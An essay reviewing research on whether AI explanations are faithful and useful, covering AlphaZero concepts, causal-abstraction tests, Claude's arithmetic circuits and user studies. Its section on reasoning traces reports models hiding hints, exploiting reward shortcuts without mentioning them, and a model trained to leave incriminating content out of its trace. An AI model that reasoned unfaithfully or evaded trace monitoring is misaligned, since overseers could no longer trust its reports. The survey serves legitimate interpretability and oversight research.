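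To examine how models represent the puzzles internally, Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read the third demonstration. They measured how often two puzzles that share a label have more similar states than two that don't. The figure would be 50% if the label made no difference. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, it was 73.4% for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or removing shapes, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for actions only slightly, to 71.6%.

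The model thus groups puzzles more by what happens to the shapes than by the designers' concepts. It is unknown whether people would group them differently. A person given the list of 16 concepts assigned the intended one to 96.75% of the puzzles, but someone sorting them freely might also put all the recolouring puzzles together. The researchers also have not altered the model's internal state to test whether it uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

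### Chess moves that grandmasters would not choose

All these comparisons use the human strategy as the standard. That makes sense for ConceptARC, which tests whether machines reason with human concepts, but on other problems an unfamiliar strategy may be better. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

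*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, but that people could learn.

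They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, so for each position the researchers had the line of play it chose and others it rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ the same for a rejected line. They searched for a list of weights v, one for each number, that solves

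$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The condition requires the weighted sum to be at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step up to T. Minimizing the total size of the weights keeps most of them at zero. A list of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so the search needs another condition to exclude it. The resulting v may represent a quality that AlphaZero's plan increases. For a quality that the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

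To find which candidate concepts were useful, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because the internal activity from human games could account for those concepts just as well as the activity from AlphaZero's games.

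The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

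| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more forward square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better only because Black's pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be lost. The grandmaster called the detour clever after seeing the analysis. For this concept, the same player went from solving none of four puzzles to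 solving two of four.

The study is small, and no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions instead of positions chosen for a concept, a control the researchers did use with the early version of AlphaZero. The players may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think players of this level are less open to such priming. Matching AlphaZero's move also isn't the same as playing better. According to the earlier version of the paper, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final-round notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had noticed.

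Even so, the first round supports the objection. Some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of the moves that a much stronger player chose. An auditor who rejected every move that grandmasters found unnatural would have rejected some of the strongest. This counts against using expert expectations as a test of quality, even in a game that people have studied for centuries.

### When a strategy has to match

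People can still check a strategy they don't recognize. The grandmaster did not expect the bishop's detour but could follow the moves to the position where it proved useful. AlphaZero's results against other players are separate evidence that its strategies work, as is the finding that its concepts improved a weaker version of the program. None of this required a readable explanation. The researchers never managed to put the concepts fully into words and taught them entirely through examples.

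Strategies are unusually easy to test in chess because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games. Even so, Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that slightly altered positions can mislead AlphaZero. In a field like lending, results come slowly and conditions change, so it is more useful than in chess to have a strategy that people recognize as evidence that the model's approach works.

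In some tasks, though, matching people's strategy is part of getting the answer right. Several rules fit the demonstrations in a ConceptARC puzzle, and only the designers' intention makes one of them correct, whereas checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Everyday instructions often work the same way as the puzzles. Suppose a clerk shows a model three letters with customers' names blacked out and asks it to do the same to a thousand more. If the model has learned to black out the first capitalized words after "Dear", it has learned the wrong rule, even if that rule fits all three letters. The rule can't be defended as a better strategy, because the clerk decides what the task is.

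Matching human strategies also matters when people have to carry out a model's plan or take over halfway. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players partly because it can calculate more, assumes its opponent will play perfectly and gains nothing by finishing sooner. People get tired and often choose safer moves that leave less room for error, so the best plan for AlphaZero may be a bad one for a grandmaster who has to finish the game alone. A chess program that coaches people has to find plans they can follow, while one that only plays other programs can use any winning strategy.

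## Whether the stated strategy is the one the model used

In the ConceptARC study, the models wrote the rules themselves. The rules matched the models' answer grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers could assess, but a model might produce a grid in one way and then write a different rule that happens to fit it. An explanation of a model's strategy can justify trust only if it is faithful, and the qualities that make it readable also make its faithfulness harder to judge.

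### Why summaries are hard to check

A summary leaves out detail, so different computations can fit it. One network could follow the bank's rule about debt, guarantors and financial strain by first working out whether the applicant shows strain. Another could memorize the three applications the rule refuses. Both would give the same outputs for all sixteen possible applications, so the rule would describe them equally well.

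The difference would matter if the bank added another sign of strain, such as a bounced cheque, and retrained the network on a few examples. A network with an internal quantity for strain might soon treat the bounced cheque like an overdraft, while one that had memorized three applications would probably have to learn each new combination separately.

Readers also tend to believe a summary that resembles their own way of solving the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. For example, a bank might blame an applicant's debts for its refusal when the model had looked only at her file number, and she might spend years paying them off. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* treats plausibility as an aim of the explainer and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

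Some evidence suggests that models that give more plausible explanations also give more faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured the faithfulness of language models' explanations by altering the models' internal states, and had GPT-4o rate their plausibility. The two scores were positively correlated, although the paper cautions that the sample was small. The comparison was between models, and larger models generally gave better explanations. It doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful.

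*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that indirect tests, such as removing the words that an explanation scores highly, can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who observe that existing tests of written explanations can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than how it works internally. To test a claim about internal steps, researchers have to change those steps.

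### Swapping internal states

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to test whether a network uses a particular algorithm. They start with an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and look for a place in the network that corresponds to each of its intermediate results. Then they change the values at that place and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's output would. If this works for every possible change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that preserves its causes and effects.

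Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. Someone proposes that it first adds a and b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c. The researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the internal state at that location. They then run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state there with the copy, a swap called an interchange intervention. If the location holds a + b, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

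A single swap can mislead. For each thing the location might hold, the table shows what the run on (1, 2, 3) would output after copying in the location's contents from each of two different runs.

| What the location holds | Copy from (4, 5, 6) | Copy from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

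With the first copy, a network that began by adding b and c would also output 12, because 1 + 11 equals 9 + 3. The second copy distinguishes the two. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

A network can answer correctly for every input and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate quantities, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagreed on six of them, so the IIA was 81.25%. Further training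 on swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers, so testing those answers could not have distinguished the two versions.

Swaps also provide more information than two common alternatives, probes and feature attributions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal state, and it may find information that the network never uses. A feature attribution applied to internal states gives each location a single score. Geiger and colleagues point out that this score does not show what information a location holds or what the network combines that information with.

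They tested their method on two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A model based on BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, and an older type of network got 46.3%. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the step-by-step logic that the dataset's creators had used to label the pairs, but they showed no sign of this logic in the older network.

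### When the translation does the work

Networks usually spread a quantity such as a + b over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore train a transformation that converts the neurons' values into a new set of quantities, swap one of these, and then convert everything back.

The translation can compute a step that the network does not. Suppose one layer of the adding network just holds a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once. A translation can turn these values into a + b, a − b and c. For the input (1, 2, 3), they are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the first value with 9, which is a + b in the run on (4, 5, 6), and translate back, we get (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. The network passes the test even though it has not yet added anything at that layer.

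Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the much more general result that researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, provided they may use any reversible translation, however complicated. The proof's other main assumptions are that the network is large enough, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can be put into a state that leads to each possible output. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that some can fail.

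Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a complex translation, a simple algorithm for choosing the name reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, whose values were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm could not be their strategy.

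In practice, though, the translation did not always produce a match. In another task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, with the objects either the same in both pairs or different in both. For one proposed algorithm, even the complex translation stayed at about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The paper attributes this to the translation's limited capacity.

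One response is to allow only simple translations. In the same study, linear translations, which only add and subtract multiples of the neurons' values, matched the name algorithm well only after a model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found a preference for linear translations intuitively appealing but could not justify it formally. Linear translations would also miss information that some networks store in more complicated ways.

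The researchers also tested the translation on new material. When they used different names in training and testing, the complex translation no longer worked well. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the models choose between names in general.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute what it means for explanation. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some translation implements it in a minimal sense, since anyone who has the translation can control the network as the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation should also predict what happens with inputs nobody has tried. For example, if a child uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and faces, she should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down once she can tell them apart. A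 contrived translation that fits only the cases already tested is unlikely to support such predictions.

This reply fits the purpose of a strategy-level explanation, which people want mainly for untested inputs. But it also means that a high IIA does not settle whether the model used the stated strategy. Restricting the translation does not fully solve this problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with linear translations, people can find strategies that aren't in the model.

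They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that this neuron has a value of −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A second neuron has a value of −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" whenever the second neuron's value is above zero.

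A linear translation replaces the two values with their sum and their difference (number minus gender). For "The man next to the counter", the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. For the same phrase with "woman", the sum is 2. If the researchers copy that sum into the run on "man" and keep the difference at 2, translating back gives 2 for number, so the model writes "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although in normal use the model would write "is" for both phrases and no part of it uses the gender neuron.

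Real models also contain information about the input that they don't use for a given task. The researchers found misleading matches of this kind in experiments on grammar and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A match is more convincing if the translation is simple, works on new kinds of input and fails on an untrained network.

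### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's account of how Claude adds is based on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To make the model's computation easier to follow, the researchers built an approximate copy of it from components that often respond to something recognizable. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see which sums activated each component.

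In the path that estimated the total of 36 + 59, components for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a component for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a component for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1. They found the same components as before, so being in a conversation had not made Claude switch to the school method.

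This is an unusually clear case of a model stating the expected strategy while using another. The stated method is correct and produces 95. It also overlaps with the model's actual computation, since both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. A teacher who saw only the sum and the explanation would have no reason to doubt either.

The mistake could still affect how far someone relies on the model. Carrying works column by column, so a person who can do it with two digits can also do it with ten. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit works only if the estimate is close enough. If the estimate for 36 + 59 had been 90, knowing that the answer ends in 5 would not have been enough to choose between 85 and 95. Someone who believed Claude's description might therefore trust it with longer sums because of an ability it had not shown.

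Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the components had the effects they seemed to have. The component for 6 + 9 was active in some texts with no written sum. In one, the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, and the year before the journal's first volume came out was one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

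In another case, the model did take a step that people would expect. It completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the tracing suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal components for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step description was incomplete.

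The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are from the successes. The approximate copy may also have missed some of the computation, so the tracing can't rule out that Claude did some carrying when it added. But Claude's description leaves out the estimate, which was half of what the researchers found.

### Testing reasoning traces

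Claude explained its addition after answering, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and the model uses the text it has written so far to produce the rest, so the trace can be part of the computation. Researchers have tried to find out how often the trace is part of the computation and what it omits.

One approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. The models could often still reach the same answer, which suggests that it did not depend on every written step. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), such work shows that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the trace as well as on the model.

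Another approach is to add something to the prompt that is likely to change the model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a statement that a professor thought a particular option was correct. Others put the answer in hidden data or in code for grading the test. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint was the only difference between the prompts, so it had probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should have mentioned it.

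Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged across the types of hint. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, and many contained a detailed argument for the suggested answer.

The researchers also trained models in environments that contained a shortcut to a high score. The models learned to use the shortcut in almost every case, but in five of the six environments it was mentioned in less than 2% of their traces. An auditor reading the traces would rarely have found it, though this is the kind of strategy auditors most need to find.

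These rates measure how often traces omit one particular cause, a hint whose answer the model can copy without any written working. A trace may be more informative when the model can't do the task without writing out its working. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this later in 2025 with clues that took some work to use, and the traces nearly always showed that work. A trace may therefore help a good deal in checking a long calculation but very little in finding a simple bias.

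Traces can also mislead without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the written reasoning favours "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* cites a similar finding for three reasoning models, from a study that used only one type of hint and one benchmark.

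More recent work separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. *Lie to Me* explains that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor if its trace leaves out important factors. Even if the model used every step in the trace, the reader may not learn why it chose its answer.

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September. The overview reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

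OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The results show that a more capable model can have less informative traces, but not that Astra's traces are usually misleading in ordinary use or that it behaves worse than Sol. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

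Changes in how companies build models could further reduce the value of traces. Astra uses looped transformers, networks that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Some of this extra computation does not have to appear as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. They were less concerned about Astra's own traces.

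### People also misreport their reasons

Zerilli and colleagues' point that people often mistake their own motives applies even to trivial choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only about 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

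Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused their behaviour, so they give a reason that would normally make sense, such as preferring a pair of stockings for its good fabric. Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers may have a similar origin, since Claude learned to explain sums from human writing.

It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss a model's explanation just because the model can be wrong about itself, but an explanation that resembles a human one is not necessarily faithful. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing shoppers' choices, and Chen and colleagues found the effect of the hints by comparing answers. With a model, researchers can also replace an internal state and run the same question again, which they cannot do with a person.

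## Experiments on whether explanations help users

A faithful explanation is useless to people who cannot follow it, and people who do follow it may still accept the model's mistakes. Experiments with users measure several outcomes, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a loan officer might read that the bank's model rejects applicants whose file number begins with a 7. She understands the explanation if she can apply this rule to a new file. She can predict the model's decisions if it rejects the applicants she expects it to reject, which also requires the explanation to be accurate. She relies on the model appropriately if she overrules its wrong decisions and accepts its right ones. She could do the first two and still approve every applicant the model approves, because she assumes it uses information she doesn't have.

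### Understanding a rule

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested whether people learn a rule better from a simplified explanation. They wrote made-up rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti as short logic programs. In a basic version of the flower rule, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves, and it lives in water or mud.

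The researchers simplified explanations in two ways. Grouping merges details that have the same consequence, so "water" and "mud" become the single entry "water or mud". Removal drops a detail that every example shares. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the leaves can't help anyone recognize the scented ones. A simplification m is acceptable for a chosen set of cases if every case F in the set satisfies

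$$m(AS(P \cup F)) = AS(m(P) \cup m(F))$$

P is the original program, and AS stands for the conclusions that follow from a program and the facts of a case. The equation requires the simplified rule to lead to the same conclusions as the original, apart from the merged or missing details.

The choice of cases affects what an explanation leaves out. An explanation that omits the spiky leaves is accurate for these flowers but would mislead someone who later found a flower with smooth leaves. If the bank's analysts took all their cases from the office where every file number begins with a 7, removal would delete the file number from the explanation, which would then fail to show the shortcut.

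For each kind of plant, participants studied two examples that fitted the rule, each with an explanation, and then classified six new plants without explanations. One group received full explanations, and the other three received explanations with grouping, removal, or both.

Participants whose explanations used grouping classified the new plants more accurately than those with full explanations, whether grouping came alone (p = 0.009) or with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy. People who got both simplifications answered faster than those with full explanations. They were also faster than those with grouping alone, which suggests that removal saves time. Neither confidence nor ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between the groups, so a survey of users would have missed the difference in how much the explanations taught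 them.

The experiment needs repeating with more people. The paper lists 99 participants, but its groups of 19, 19, 15 and 44 add up to 97. The overall test for an effect on accuracy gave p = 0.049, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value of 0.009 does not seem to be corrected for the six possible comparisons between pairs of groups. Multiplying it by six, a strict but common correction, gives 0.054.

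The rules were explicit programs, not learned models, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation should contain. This makes the experiment a clean test of understanding, but it provides no evidence about reliance because participants never had to decide whether to accept a system's output. Explanations may also help only when a task is of intermediate complexity, a point for which Saribatur and colleagues cite *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* by Ai and colleagues (2021). They suggest that removal may have failed to raise accuracy because the full explanations were already simple enough.

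### Predicting the model

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of explaining the same learned models in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained one neural network to classify wine as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each using six attributes. One group of participants saw a list of weights, with one number to multiply by each attribute. A second group saw a decision tree, and a third saw sometimes one and sometimes the other. This comes close to comparing feature-level and strategy-level explanations, because a list of weights treats each attribute separately, while a tree can show that one attribute matters only in combination with another.

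The researchers measured how well 340 participants could predict a network's output. Each participant first guessed the output in 40 trials, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others. In another 40 trials, they tried to reverse the network's answer by changing a single attribute.

Neither kind of explanation was better overall. On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The researchers give two likely reasons: the mushroom data contain more non-linear relationships, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The first reason is consistent with the argument for strategy-level explanations.

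However, people found the tree hard to remember. When the researchers hid it, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both tasks, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wine, people who had learned from the weights still predicted 72.3% of the outputs after the weights were hidden. A loan officer who reads a rule in training may have forgotten it by the time she assesses an applicant.

Reversing the network's answer was harder still. On the wine data, people shown weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials, and people shown rules in only 26.8%. The refused loan applicant faces a similar task when she wants to know what she could change. Participants who relied on remembered thresholds may have changed the values too cautiously, although a tree should help here because it shows the thresholds at which the answer changes.

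These figures probably overstate how useful both explanations are. The researchers excluded another 300 people, almost as many as took part, who failed a few screening questions about the display and the explanations. Both explanations also only approximated the networks. The researchers chose cases in which the explanation's prediction matched the network's 90% of the time, so someone who followed an explanation perfectly would have been wrong about one output in ten.

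People can also predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding the model. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting models' outputs from feature scores. Some saw scores that showed how important each attribute was, but not the direction of its effect. A few of these students looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values. One chose the first label whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol.

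When the scores did show a direction, students added up the bars on each side and chose the larger total. This is a sensible way to read the display, but it reveals the output they are supposed to predict, so they can answer correctly without knowing why the model treats vinegar as it does. A better test would hide the scores and ask students to predict the model's output for a new wine.

### Finding errors in written reasoning

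Language models can present their reasoning in many formats, and the one people like best may not be the easiest to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats, all generated by GPT-5. The researchers kept only problems where every format led to the right answer, then planted one error in some of the written reasoning. Fifty participants had to find the faulty step or say there was none.

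| Format | Preferred overall | Planted error located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but people located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with nearly all the errors in plain steps. A plan may look more like a strategy than a list of steps does, but the reader has to compare the plan with the solution.

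The differences in false alarms are less convincing. Each participant judged each format on only one problem, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% probably reflects the answers of about three people. The researchers also planted errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, so they did not test all six on the same material. They report no significance tests in the main text.

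Lim and colleagues also tried to measure comprehension, by asking participants which step led most directly to the answer. They calculated how much participants agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were low, ranging from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the majority vote, but agreement is an imperfect measure because several people can agree on the wrong step. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tested 18 graduate students on comprehension questions that had right answers, and found little difference between formats. Scores were 82% for a graph, 82% for a vote and 79% for a debate.

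Participants also said they would rely most on the plain steps, with an average rating of 4.04 out of 5. The researchers had selected problems with correct final answers, so this trust was not misplaced, but the study can't show whether the same format would lead people to accept a wrong answer.

The errors planted by Lim and colleagues were wrong calculations and false premises, which people can find by reading the explanation carefully. An unfaithful explanation may contain neither kind of error, so someone who found every planted error would still find nothing wrong with Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1.

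### Accepting right and wrong answers

To measure reliance, researchers have to include wrong outputs and count how many people accept them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

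The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
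| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's results do not support its abstract's claims that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

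The statistical tests support a narrower conclusion. People who saw both sides judged more answers correctly than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). On either measure, they did not differ significantly from people who saw traces. The researchers compared each group only with the two-sided one, so they did not directly test whether traces were better than no explanation. The groups were also too small to settle whether traces help. One-sided arguments are a reason to worry, because they led people to accept more wrong answers than any other condition did.

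Participants' sense of understanding was unreliable. After each answer, the researchers asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. For one-sided arguments, 83.0% of responses were yes, although the model that wrote them had been asked to defend an answer it was given. For traces, 56.5% were yes, although these were the only explanations R1 produced while working out the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not.

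Two-sided arguments seem useful, but they do not explain the model's strategy. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make in such a calculation, but did not claim that R1 had made any of them. The arguments may have worked partly by reminding people that the answer could be wrong. A simple warning might have had the same effect on wrong answers, but it probably would not have made people accept more right ones, as the two-sided arguments did.

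The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, far more than a user would expect from a good model. If people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 95% of the time, those who saw both sides would judge about 67 of every 100 answers correctly, and those who saw traces about 74. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct on 95. In practice, people would probably learn to accept more of such a model's answers. Still, an explanation that encourages doubt is most useful where errors are common or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

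### When people know something the model doesn't

A loan officer may know something about an applicant that is missing from the model's data. An explanation that shows what information the model used should make it easier for her to see when to overrule it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people in a hiring task. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

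Participants judged 40 invented job candidates with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A formula determined which candidates were worth hiring, giving education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and Gemini saw only education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that Gemini did not have this information. Participants decided alone first, then saw Gemini's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct one.

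One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw a brief version of its reasoning, and the third saw a long version.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information for people | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

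People rightly agreed with the AI less often once they had more information than it had. But agreement fell less among those who saw its reasoning, and they benefited less from their extra information. The length of the reasoning did not affect how often people agreed, which suggests that its presence mattered more than the number of arguments in it.

"Crowds out" is a strong description of these results. People in every group used their extra information, and seeing the reasoning reduced a gain of about 18 points by two or three. Part of that reduction may come from how the researchers measured the gain, which they calculated from accuracy on the first 20 candidates. They report that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy on those candidates, because following the AI was usually a good idea. A group that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve, even if it uses the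 new information equally well.

The agreement rates are better evidence of over-reliance. Showing the reasoning raised agreement by one or two points when the AI had the same information as the participants, but by about four points when it lacked the most important factor. Agreement was lower in the second case, so it had more room to rise, but it should not have risen more when the AI deserved less trust.

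All the participants in this experiment already knew the AI's flaw, that it ignored personality fit. They could compare its strategy with what they knew about the task, but seeing its reasoning still made them slightly less willing to overrule it. The premise that people adjust their reliance after such a comparison is therefore only partly true, at least for people with no experience of the task. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts could be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed when the reasoning uses their field's jargon.

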